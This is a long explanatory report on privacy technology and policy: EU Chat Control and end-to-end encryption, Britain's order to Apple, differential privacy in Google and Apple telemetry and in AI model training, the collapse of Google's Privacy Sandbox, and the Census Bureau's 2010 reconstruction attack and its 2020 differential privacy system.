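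On 3 December 2024 officials from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. Two weeks later CISA told senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and named Signal as an example. The government was now recommending apps that its own police had complained about for a decade. But the FBI kept its position and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, by which it means a system whose operator can still produce readable messages for a court.

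The advice came too late to explain Messenger's default or Apple's promise to improve the security of RCS, but it weakened the claim that only people with something to hide need encryption. Default encryption also protects people who never hear such advice. Signal protects a politician's messages only if the other person uses it too.

Children also need confidentiality. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) was written to permit scanning, but it describes end-to-end encryption as important for the security of children's communications and warns that malicious outsiders could exploit any weakening of it. It adds that victims of abuse need secure ways to talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer.

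Some child-safety advocates propose client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a message before encrypting it. The Internet Watch Foundation considers the technology for matching known images effective and privacy-preserving. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) recounts a 2021 argument by a group of cryptographers that scanning on the device amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's phones. Users cannot inspect the list of forbidden images, and a government could demand additions to it.

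Searching for new images or grooming also requires software to guess, so it can flag innocent messages by mistake. An error rate of one in a thousand would produce a million false alarms for every billion innocent messages. Matching known images is far more accurate, but it cannot find a child whose abuse nobody has recorded before.

Defenders of encryption say police can still search suspects' devices, work undercover and use records of who contacted whom. These methods work best once police have a suspect, whereas scanning often provides the first lead. No published study measures how many children would be rescued with and without scanning, or how many people would be harmed by the weaker security.

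### Chat Control, 2022–2026

The European Union has fought publicly over this question for more than four years. Since December 2020 its privacy law has covered messaging apps, so providers need an exception to scan messages voluntarily. The EU created a temporary one in 2021. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call Chat Control. It would originally have let authorities order providers to scan messages, including encrypted ones, but the proposal later changed a great deal.

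| Text | End-to-end encrypted messages | Other private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, May 2022 | Compulsory scanning if ordered | Compulsory scanning if ordered |
| Parliament's position, November 2023 | Excluded | Orders approved by a judge, as a last resort |
| Council's position, November 2025 | No orders, and no weakening of encryption | Voluntary scanning for known images, new images and grooming |
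| Interim rules, July 2026 | Excluded | Voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 |
| Irish presidency's plan, leaked December 2026 | Express protection dropped from the voluntary rules | Voluntary scanning made permanent |

According to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025), disputes over privacy and encryption kept the Council, which represents the member states, from agreeing its position until 26 November 2025. The Council dropped compulsory scanning but asked the Commission to reconsider it within three years.

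The temporary exception expired on 3 April 2026, and the EU adopted a new one in July. Members of Parliament voted 322 to 255 for an amendment limiting scanning to suspects identified by a judge, but it failed because it needed an absolute majority of all members. The new rules exclude any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

*EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* quotes a post by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, calling this exemption symbolic because providers do not scan encrypted chats anyway. He is right about current practice, but the words "will be applied" seem to cover a message that a phone has not encrypted yet, which would prevent a provider from relying on the exception to justify client-side scanning. New Instagram messages no longer have this protection.

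By 29 June, negotiators had settled almost everything in the permanent law except the detection of abuse, according to *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026). Parliament still wants to limit searches to specific users and known images, with a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). At least nine governments want providers to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages, including for new images and grooming.

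The EU's rules on voluntary scanning seemed set to exempt encrypted messages until a leak on 1 December. The German bar association warned that Ireland, which chairs the Council, now proposed to remove the express protection for these messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the association fears this would open the way to client-side scanning. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU on the same day to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating round is on 8 December 2026, and Reuter considered a deal far from certain. Without one, the interim rules continue until April 2028.

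Chat Control, the European Commission's proposal, has not yet forced any messenger to weaken its encryption. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger while the proposal was still pending, so the threat of a law did not deter the company.

### Britain's order to Apple

A secret order to one company had a much faster effect. In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to give it access to data that customers anywhere in the world had protected with Advanced Data Protection, the optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups end to end. British law forbids companies to reveal such orders, but the Washington Post reported this one on 7 February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off. The company said it had never built a back door and never would.

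Apple also challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, which in April refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. By then the order had caused a dispute with the US government, because it covered Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order, limited to British users.

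As on Instagram, Apple withdrew an optional protection and kept the default ones. iMessage, health records and saved passwords remained end-to-end encrypted in Britain, but British customers could no longer choose to prevent Apple from accessing their iCloud backups, including the messages stored in them. To keep their messages out of Apple's reach, they and the people they write to would have to stop backing up their phones to iCloud.

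## Differential privacy in commercial software: telemetry at Google and Apple, and the failure of the Privacy Sandbox

End-to-end encryption suits data that a company doesn't need to see. But software makers also want to know how people use their products, including which emoji they choose and which websites crash. They collect these statistics, called telemetry, automatically from users' devices. Google in 2014 and Apple in 2016 built differential privacy into parts of their telemetry, and it soon covered millions of people. Google later attempted a much more ambitious project, the Privacy Sandbox, to replace the cookies that advertisers use to follow people around the web. It abandoned most of that plan in October 2025.

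### Randomised response

Google's and Apple's telemetry systems both build on randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 people have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone who has cheated says "yes" 75% of the time, 50% because the first coin requires a truthful answer and 25% by chance. Someone who hasn't cheated says "yes" 25% of the time. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other. Differential privacy writes this maximum ratio as e^ε, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

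The researcher can still work out the total. If p is the true share of cheats and Y is the share of people who say "yes", then

Y = 0.5p + 0.25, so p = 2(Y − 0.25)

If 350 of the 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. The coins make this estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. With a million people, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points, so the method suits companies with many users.

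Asking the same person repeatedly destroys the protection, because the person gives the true answer about three times in four. According to *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), if someone says "yes" 75 times out of 100, the chance that the truth is "no" is about 1.4 in a trillion trillion. Telemetry software may report every day, so Google needed a method that would still protect people after many reports.

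### RAPPOR in Chrome

Erlingsson and colleagues solved the problem by randomising twice. When Google used their system, RAPPOR, to find out which homepages people had set in Chrome, it worked like this:

1. Chrome starts with a row of 128 zeros. Two mathematical functions turn the homepage's address into two positions in the row, and Chrome changes those positions to ones.
2. For each position, Chrome keeps the real value with a probability of 25% and otherwise replaces it with a coin flip. It stores this noisy row and reuses it for as long as the homepage stays the same.
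3. For each report, Chrome randomises the stored row again. It sends a stored one as a one 75% of the time, and a stored zero as a one 50% of the time.
4. Google combines millions of reports and tests which addresses from a list of candidates would explain the pattern.

Someone who averaged a user's reports over many years could recover only the stored row, which is itself mostly noise. The second round of noise stops that row from being used to identify the user's browser.

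Google wanted the data because malicious software often changes a browser's homepage or search engine without the user's consent. Collecting everyone's homepage directly would have intruded on their privacy, but without any data Google could not see which hijackers were most common. About 14 million people who had agreed to share usage statistics sent daily reports, each with an ε of 0.53. The analysis found 31 unexpected homepages. An address had to appear in about 14,000 users' reports before Google could detect it.

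The noise also limited what Google's engineers could learn. Erlingsson and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that N reports can reveal at most about √N/10 different answers, or 1,000 answers from 100 million reports and 10,000 from 10 billion. Google engineers reported in a 2017 paper (reproduced in Haddadi, *Building User-Centred Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2024) that RAPPOR had handled up to billions of reports a day, but that developers had not got a useful signal from it in "a substantial fraction of cases". Developers also could not explore the data or check it by hand, as they could with ordinary telemetry.

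The engineers proposed a replacement called PROCHLO, in which an intermediary removes the senders' identities, mixes the reports and forwards only those that enough people have sent. This requires much less noise, but users have to trust the intermediary.

### Apple's system and its hidden epsilon

Google introduced RAPPOR "to little fanfare", according to the digital rights group Access Now. Apple announced its own system on stage at its developers' conference in June 2016. The system randomises data on the device before sending it, and initially covered emoji, newly typed words, search hints and links into apps. Apple did not publish its ε.

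Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the values by taking Apple's software apart. They decompiled the code, watched it run and changed its settings to see what happened. Korolova had also helped to design RAPPOR. For each kind of data, they found an ε per item and a daily allowance of items:

| Data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | Privacy loss allowed per day |
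|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The actual limit was 6 a day on the Mac, where the app links didn't seem to work yet, and 14 a day on the iPhone, which had a smaller allowance for new words. The daily limit renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so the total over a device's lifetime was unlimited.

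These values of ε are large. Francis writes in *differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theorists generally regard an ε below 1 as probably acceptable. In a yes-or-no survey with an ε of 14, a person would give a false answer about once in 1.2 million responses.

In September 2017 Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired the example of a phone that reports daily, with an ε of 14, on whether its user has a medical condition that affects one person in a million. After one report the company could be about 50% sure that the user had the condition, and after two it would be almost certain. This is a worst case, because it applies the whole daily allowance to a single fact. Apple's daily ε of 14 covered four kinds of data, and the health setting that Tang and colleagues found on the Mac allowed only two items a week, each with an ε of 1.

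Apple made a similar objection, telling Wired that the researchers should not have added up the values for unrelated kinds of data, since Apple did not link a user's emoji to their health data. It also said that it discarded identifiers such as internet addresses, did not build profiles of individuals over time, and collected data only from people who had opted in. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to protect people even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

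Apple was probably right that the daily total overstated what its staff could learn in practice. But its defence depended on company policy, which users could not check, and the point of adding noise on the device is that users don't have to trust that policy.

Apple later published its ε values in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which gives 4 per report for emoji, search hints and typing suggestions, and 2 for health data. Another version of the document gives 8 for typing suggestions. Even with the lower figures, the allowed loss across all six kinds of data with published values adds up to 38 a day, more than twice the total that Tang and colleagues had criticised. Apple became more open after outsiders complained, perhaps because of their complaints, but it did not add more noise.

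High values of ε make real attacks possible. The Computational Privacy Group (2022) at Imperial College London showed that someone with a series of one user's randomised reports could infer which group of items the user preferred. Brogan explains in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* that this could reveal the skin tone a person usually chose for emoji, or their political leanings from website data. The attacker would have to know which reports came from the same person, and Apple says it removes that link.

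### Why Google and Apple adopted it

Google and Apple both wanted data they had been reluctant to collect directly. Google's engineers described this dilemma in the RAPPOR paper, and Apple similarly explained that useful data, such as what people type, is personal. The Loop's *Apple's "differential privacy" is about collecting your data—but not your data* (2016) quoted Wired's prediction that Apple would probably now send more user data to its servers than ever. Differential privacy made this extra collection easier to defend without requiring the companies to give up anything they already had.

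Public image also mattered, at least to Apple. It presented differential privacy to a worldwide audience but kept ε secret for more than a year, although nobody can judge the protection without knowing it. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, argue that companies often adopt such methods to improve their brand. That motive does not explain RAPPOR well, because Google barely advertised it.

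Telemetry was also an easy place to start. Google and Apple each wrote the software on the device and ran the servers that received the reports, so neither needed anyone else's agreement. They wanted statistics about very large groups of users, where noise distorts results least. Schneider and colleagues point out that most businesses want to know about individual customers, and that each use of differential privacy needs its own design. Twenty years after differential privacy was invented, large deployments remain limited to narrow uses at rich institutions.

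### Differential privacy in AI products

Apple now uses differential privacy to improve Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features it announced in 2024. One feature, Genmoji, draws a new emoji from a written request. Apple asks the device of each person who shares analytics whether the device has seen a particular phrase, and the device sends either the true answer or a random one. Hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can discover it.

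That doesn't work for whole emails, which are almost all different. Apple therefore starts with synthetic emails, written by a language model without any user's data:

1. Apple converts each synthetic email into a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length, and sends the lists to a small number of participating devices.
2. Each device does the same with a few of its user's recent emails and finds the synthetic one that is most similar.
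3. The device reports its choice with noise added, so that Apple learns which synthetic emails are the most popular overall but not which one any device chose.
4. Apple uses the popular emails to train or test its models, or varies them and repeats the process. For example, it might turn a message about tennis into one about football.

The real emails never leave the device. But Apple's account of both methods gives no ε, so outsiders again cannot tell how strong the guarantee is.

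Google has gone further and trained an entire language model with differential privacy. A language model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them to strangers. The usual private training method limits how much any one passage can change the model at each step, then adds noise to the change. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which Google trained this way on the same mix of data as its Gemma 2 models. It was then the largest openly released model of its kind, though it is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

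Google set VaultGemma's ε at no more than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is a strict limit by Apple's standards, but it applies to each sequence rather than each person, so someone whose address appears in hundreds of sequences gets much less protection than someone whose address appears in one.

VaultGemma is also less accurate than ordinary models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored models by the share of factual statements in their writing that were correct:

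| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, released in 2019 | 27.7% | 39.1% |

On science, VaultGemma did about as well as a model six years older. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and different training data rather than from privacy. But Google's own team acknowledges that private training still makes a model less useful. A company that trains a model privately therefore gets a weaker product, whereas noisy telemetry gave Google and Apple data they would otherwise have gone without.

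### What the Privacy Sandbox was meant to replace

An advertising company places its code on many websites. When someone visits one of them, such as an online shoe shop, the code can store a cookie in their browser. If they later visit another, such as a news site, the browser sends the cookie back to the company, which learns that the same person visited both. People call this a third-party cookie because it belongs to neither the visitor nor the site.

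Safari and Brave block third-party cookies by default, with some exceptions. Firefox keeps a separate set of cookies for each site, so a company cannot use them to connect the visits. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, wanted to remove the cookies from Chrome without ending targeted advertising. It launched the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019. The idea was that Chrome itself would keep track of what users did and give advertisers only limited information, through new software interfaces such as these:

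- Topics sorted the sites a person visited into broad interests and told advertisers a few recent ones, occasionally with a random one mixed in.
- Protected Audience let the shoe shop ask Chrome to remember a visitor's interest in shoes. When the visitor opened another site, Chrome held the auction for the advertising space on the visitor's own device, so the shop could show its advertisement without learning where the visitor had gone.
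- Attribution Reporting matched clicks on advertisements with later purchases, and sent advertisers the results after a delay and with random noise.

These interfaces didn't all offer the same protection. Google researchers proved that the reports from Attribution Reporting satisfied differential privacy, but other researchers found that advertisers could combine a person's topics over time to recognise them on different sites. Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox*, note that Google often went ahead without agreement from other browser makers.

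### The deadline moves, then disappears

The fullest timeline comes from Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Google plans to remove third-party cookies within two years |
| January 2021 | The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opens an investigation |
| July 2022 | Google moves the removal to the second half of 2024 |
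| July–September 2023 | Chrome makes the main interfaces generally available |
| January 2024 | Chrome restricts third-party cookies for 1% of users |
| April 2024 | Google postpones the removal again |
| July 2024 | Google drops the removal and plans to ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | Google drops the plan to ask users |
| October 2025 | Google announces the end of most of the interfaces, and the CMA releases it from its commitments |
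| January 2026 | Chrome marks the interfaces as obsolete, with removal due that summer |

The CMA investigated because Google ran the most popular browser and competed with companies that relied on that browser's cookies. Without the cookies, Google would still know a lot about people from its search engine, YouTube and their Google accounts. Many of its rivals had no comparable source of data, so a measure that protected users could also have strengthened Google's hold on advertising.

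In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to design the new interfaces to favour its own advertising business, and not to remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied about competition. When Google postponed the removal in April 2024, it said the CMA needed time to examine the results of industry tests.

The CMA slowed the plan, but it is less clear whether the CMA caused its failure. It never forbade Google to remove the cookies, and Google alone decided in July 2024 to drop the plan to remove them. Google also faced complaints from advertisers and publishers, and a risk to its own revenue. Still, the years of review gave opponents time to object, and each delay gave advertising companies more reason to doubt the next deadline.

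### How much the advertising industry used it

Beugin and colleagues measured the use of 13 interfaces from January 2020 to April 2026. They relied mainly on Chrome's published statistics on how often each feature runs as people browse, supplemented by monthly scans of the 100,000 most popular sites. Use began to climb in mid-2023, when the interfaces became generally available and the industry expected to lose third-party cookies the following year. By the third quarter of 2024, use had levelled off or, for some interfaces, begun to fall. Attribution Reporting peaked at 23.1% of page loads, Topics at 14% and Protected Audience at 5.7%.

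The timing suggests that companies were preparing for the deadline and lost interest when it disappeared. But quarterly averages are too coarse to show whether growth stopped before or after the postponement in April 2024, and Beugin and colleagues describe the order inconsistently. If growth stopped before the postponement, companies may already have expected another delay, or those willing to experiment may have finished setting up. The same few companies accounted for most of the use from 2023 to 2025.

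*The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examines the last months more closely. Every week from 23 June 2025 to 5 January 2026, the researchers' software visited the 10,000 most popular sites from a server in Europe. It recorded which interfaces ran before it responded to the cookie banner, after it accepted cookies and after it refused them.

When the software accepted cookies, Protected Audience ran on about 8% of sites in late June but on almost none by early August, more than two months before Google announced its end. Of the 265 organisations that had registered to use the restricted interfaces, only 50 used any part of the Privacy Sandbox in the first week and 41 in the last, including the parts that required no registration. Another interface, Shared Storage, ran on about a fifth of sites, but almost all of that use came from Google's own advertising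 service, DoubleClick. After DoubleClick stopped using it in November, Shared Storage ran on almost no sites.

Grib and colleagues conclude that the industry was leaving the Privacy Sandbox before Google gave up on it. That is true if giving up means the October 2025 announcement, but their study began almost a year after Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies. It therefore cannot show whether companies would have adopted the Sandbox's interfaces if Google had kept its deadline for removing cookies.

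Partitioned cookies were the only advertising-related feature that became common. A company can mark a cookie so that the browser keeps a separate copy for each site, as Firefox does automatically. This takes one extra word in the code that sets the cookie and also works in Firefox and Safari. Grib and colleagues found partitioned cookies on about half of the sites, but 75% still had ordinary long-lasting third-party cookies. According to Beugin and colleagues, only 6.7% of third-party cookies were partitioned on average. Most companies had added the safer cookies without giving up the old ones, and DoubleClick itself used ordinary cookies far more often than partitioned ones.

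### Why Google could not repeat its success with HTTPS

Chrome had helped move the web to HTTPS by showing warnings on sites that did not use it. Those sites could switch to a working technology at little or no cost, without losing anything they wanted to keep. To adopt the Privacy Sandbox, advertising companies had to rebuild their systems around interfaces that Google was still changing, and they would then know less about the people they wanted to reach. As long as third-party cookies worked, a company that switched early would have paid for the change and put itself at a disadvantage.

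The Sandbox therefore depended on Google removing third-party cookies, which it had much less freedom to do than to add HTTPS warnings. Removing the cookies would take data away from Google's advertising rivals, which raised a competition problem that the HTTPS warnings did not. Google also had its own revenue to protect. Safari, Firefox and Brave restricted third-party cookies without waiting for the industry to adopt a replacement, but none of their makers had an advertising business as large as Google's.

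Grib and colleagues suspect that only regulation could now force a major change. Privacy regulators would have to enforce new rules better than they enforce the current consent rules. Even after the software refused cookies, outside companies stored long-lasting ones on more than 40% of the sites. Any new rule that let Google decide which companies receive data would also raise the CMA's earlier concern about competition.

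## The 2020 US census adopts differential privacy

The Privacy Sandbox failed partly because Google needed advertising companies to use it. The US Census Bureau could adopt differential privacy without the agreement of anyone outside the government, because it collects people's answers, adds the noise and publishes the results itself. In August 2021 it released the first detailed figures from the 2020 census, with noise added under the central model. States use these figures to draw voting districts, and census data guide the distribution of at least $675 billion of federal money a year. Many people who relied on the figures objected, but they had no other census to use.

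### Title 13 and record swapping

Until 1850, US marshals posted each household's census answers in the town square. Since 1954, Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, has forbidden the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify a particular person's data. Breaking this rule is a crime (Dwork, 2026, *An American privacy emergency*). But the law does not specify how to prevent identification or how small the risk must be, so the Bureau's officials have always had to decide both.

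Through 1980 the Census Bureau mostly used suppression, leaving out tables about very small groups. The 1970 census, for example, withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. Data users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau realised that suppression did not fully protect people, as Abowd and Hawes explain in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022).

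In 1990 the Bureau turned to swapping. Suppose a block has one Asian family, with two adults and two children. Before making its tables, the Bureau finds another family of two adults and two children in a nearby area and exchanges the two records, so the tables place each family on the other's block. In 2000 and 2010 it chose unusual households and those on small blocks more often than others. Because the households in each swap had the same number of people and of adults, swapping did not change any block's total population or number of adults. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret because knowing it could help someone undo the swaps.

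Meanwhile, the Bureau published more and more detail. The 2010 census produced about 150 billion statistics from the answers of 309 million people. Many described a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses, and inhabited blocks had about 50 residents on average. When the Bureau's policy committee approved the 2010 tables, it wrote that the problem of protecting such small blocks "is real" and needed attention before 2020.

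The Bureau had already adopted differential privacy in 2008 for a smaller product, OnTheMap, a web tool that shows where workers live and work. Three of the researchers behind that work, John Abowd, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, later helped build the system for the 2020 census. The Bureau could therefore have considered differential privacy for the 2010 census, but it kept using swapping.

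### Working out a block's residents from its tables

Swapping assumes that an outsider sees only tables and not individual records. With enough tables, the outsider can calculate the records. Suppose five people live on a block, and the Bureau publishes three tables about them:

| Table | Under 18 | 18–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex by age | 1 male, 1 female | 1 male, 1 female | 1 male |
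| Race by age | 1 White, 1 Asian | 1 White, 1 Asian | 1 White |

| Table | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Race by sex | 2 White, 1 Asian | 1 White, 1 Asian |

No table gives anyone's sex, age and race together. But the first one lists the residents: a girl, a boy, a woman, a man and a retired man. Call them g, b, w, m and r, and give each the value 1 if that person is Asian and 0 if White. The other two tables then provide five equations:

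g + b = 1
w + m = 1
r = 0
b + m + r = 1
g + w = 1

Only two of the 32 possible combinations satisfy all five equations. Either the boy and the woman are Asian, or the girl and the man are. If the Bureau also publishes a fourth table, giving race by sex for adults only, and it shows two White men and one Asian woman, then w = 1, so m = 0, g = 0 and b = 1. The outsider now has a complete record for all five residents. A neighbour who knows that Alice is the only woman of working age on the block can tell how she answered the race question.

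Computer scientists call this database reconstruction. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that publishing too many statistics too accurately makes it possible. Swapping does not prevent reconstruction, although the outsider recovers the swapped records rather than the true ones. Adding noise to the counts hinders it, because the equations may then contradict one another, or many different sets of residents may fit them about equally well.

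### The Bureau attacks its own 2010 census

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bureau tried this on real data. The Bureau turned 34 of the 180 sets of tables from 2010 into equations and solved them with commercial software, aiming to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity.

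For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of residents fits the tables if some ages are grouped into bands such as 30–34. Without two of the tables on race, such blocks held 83 million people, so extra tables removed ambiguity, as in the block of five. Nationally, 92% of the reconstructed records matched a person's true answers, though only 47% did when the age had to be exact. Swapping had made little difference, because the swapped file still matched the true answers for 96% of people.

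These records had no names, so the Bureau took names from files it had bought from four companies, which also listed people's addresses, sex and dates of birth. For each named person, it looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and attached that record's race and ethnicity to the name. It then checked the result against the person's real census answers. It repeated the test with names, addresses and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with nearly perfect information.

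| Source of names | People on the list | Matched to a record | Correct | Correct share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial files | 287 million | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| The census itself | 276 million | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

The commercial files were poor. Only 37% of their records listed the right person on the right block with the right sex and age group. Better files existed in 2010, and still better ones by 2020.

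The Bureau revised its results several times. In 2019 it reported 52 million correct identifications using the commercial files, and it later raised that figure to 68 million. For the attacker with nearly perfect information, it first reported 179 million and then 209 million. Percentages also differ between its publications because it divided by different totals.

### Was it better than guessing?

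Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had not tested how many matches would occur by chance. They compared the omission to running a clinical trial without a control group. They then simulated random residents and concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches.

The Bureau replied that the critics' method inflated the result by letting one real person count as a match for several invented ones. But the critics were right that the experiment needed a comparison, and the later paper supplied one. Many blocks are mostly of one race, so an attacker could guess that everyone belongs to the block's largest racial and ethnic group. With the commercial files, this guess was correct for 45.9% of the matched people, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. The tens of millions of identifications that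 the Bureau first announced were therefore weak evidence of a leak.

Unlike the guess, the reconstruction still works for people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues tested both on people who were outside their block's largest group and were the only person there of their sex and age group, on blocks where the tables had just one solution. The reconstruction was correct for about 95% of the people it matched, while the guess was correct for about 3%. The tables would have contained nothing about such a person if they had not answered the census.

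About 3.4 million people fit this description. Even with the best list of names, the attack matched only 2.4 million of them, 2.3 million correctly. They are a small part of the population, but they live in the unusual households that swapping was supposed to protect.

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. In the block of five, for example, three tables left two possible answers. The Bureau responded by calculating how far any two solutions could differ. At most 20% of records nationwide could change in race or ethnicity, and on 70% of blocks none could. This answers Muralidhar's objection for those blocks, but not for blocks where the tables still allow several reconstructions.

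The experiment has other limits. Everyone who worked on it was a Bureau employee or contractor at the time, and it revealed only race and ethnicity, which many people do not consider secret. Abowd and colleagues reply that other census tables could expose same-sex marriages, adoptions and households with more people than their leases allow, but they did not try to infer any of these.

### The alternatives to differential privacy

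A leak in the 2010 tables did not by itself require differential privacy. The Bureau could have swapped more households or gone back to suppression. It tested several options on the 2010 data by repeating the attack on the most exposed people:

| Protection | How often the attack was right |
|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 98% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 76% |
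| The 2020 system | 22% |
| No attack: a random guess based on the block's racial make-up | 21% |

The 5% test did worse than the 2010 method because it did not concentrate on small blocks, whereas the 2010 method did. Heavy swapping also damaged the statistics. In a separate test, a strengthened form of swapping changed the number of children in a county by 256 on average, compared with 10 under differential privacy. The 1980 suppression rules would have removed up to 88% of the block tables that states use for redistricting.

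These results favour differential privacy, but the Bureau chose which versions to compare. Abowd and Hawes acknowledge that people can legitimately debate how much protection is enough. They also say the Bureau did not consider wider use of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones) because it would have needed even more research and could not have been ready for a test in 2018.

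### The TopDown Algorithm

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe the system that the Bureau built. If it had added noise only to blocks, the errors would have accumulated when users added blocks together into cities and counties. The software therefore starts with the whole country and works down:

1. It takes a few true figures that it may not change. These are each state's total population, the number of homes on each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters there, such as prisons and student halls.
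2. It divides the country's population into 2,016 categories by race, Hispanic ethnicity, voting age and type of residence. It counts the people in each category, as well as totals such as the number of adults, and adds random noise to the counts.
3. It looks for whole numbers, none below zero, that come as close as possible to the noisy counts and agree with one another and with the fixed figures.
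4. It does the same for the states, whose figures must add up to the national ones, and then for counties, tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people), groups of blocks and single blocks.
5. It writes one artificial record for each person, and the Bureau makes its tables from these records.

Swapping had left each block's population exact, but differential privacy adds noise to it. In a test on the 2010 data, the new system changed a block's population by 4.9 people on average and a county's by 1.8, even though a county usually contains many hundreds of blocks.

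The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of its senior officials, chose the privacy-loss parameter, ε. As the Bureau released test versions and users complained about errors, the committee raised it:

| Version | ε for data on people | ε for data on homes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 tests | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 tests | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
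| Main April 2021 test | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The committee mainly asked for the smallest ε that would meet an accuracy target, rather than setting a level of privacy and accepting whatever accuracy resulted. The share of an area's largest racial or ethnic group had to stay within five percentage points of the true figure in at least 95% of areas, initially those with 500 or more people. Finding the settings took more than 600 full runs on the 2010 data. After the April 2021 test, the Bureau received 48 detailed comments, and the committee met for four and a half hours between 3 and 8 June to settle the final ε. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* explains that most of the increase in ε went toward making population totals and counts by race and ethnicity more accurate for areas larger than a block.

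An ε of 19.61 is a very weak limit, because it allows one person's data to make a result up to about 330 million times as likely. The Bureau also used a variant of differential privacy that allows a tiny chance of exceeding this limit.

This number understates people's protection in practice because it covers all the published figures at every level of geography. Only 4% of the privacy loss for data on people comes from the counts for single blocks. If someone already knows which group of blocks a person lives in and wants to find the block, the limit on what they can learn is an ε of roughly 3. In the Bureau's tests, the attack on the most exposed people did hardly better than a random guess. But the tests covered only one attack, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of.

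### Errors from noise and errors from the correction

The random noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so its errors tend to cancel out over many areas. The correction in step 3 adds errors that don't tend to cancel out. Suppose two blocks have no Asian residents, and noise changes one count to 2 and the other to −2. Their total is still correct, but the software has to replace −2 with 0, which raises the total to 2. Since the total for the surrounding area is already fixed, the software must also subtract two people elsewhere, usually from a larger count.

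As a result, the correction moves people from large groups to small ones. In the test on the 2010 data, 191,175 blocks had homes but no residents, and the system gave them an average of 2.7 people each, or about half a million in all. A typical block with more than 1,000 residents lost 26. The most racially diverse fifth of block groups lost 2.9 people on average, while the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. Noise alone would have left these average changes close to zero.

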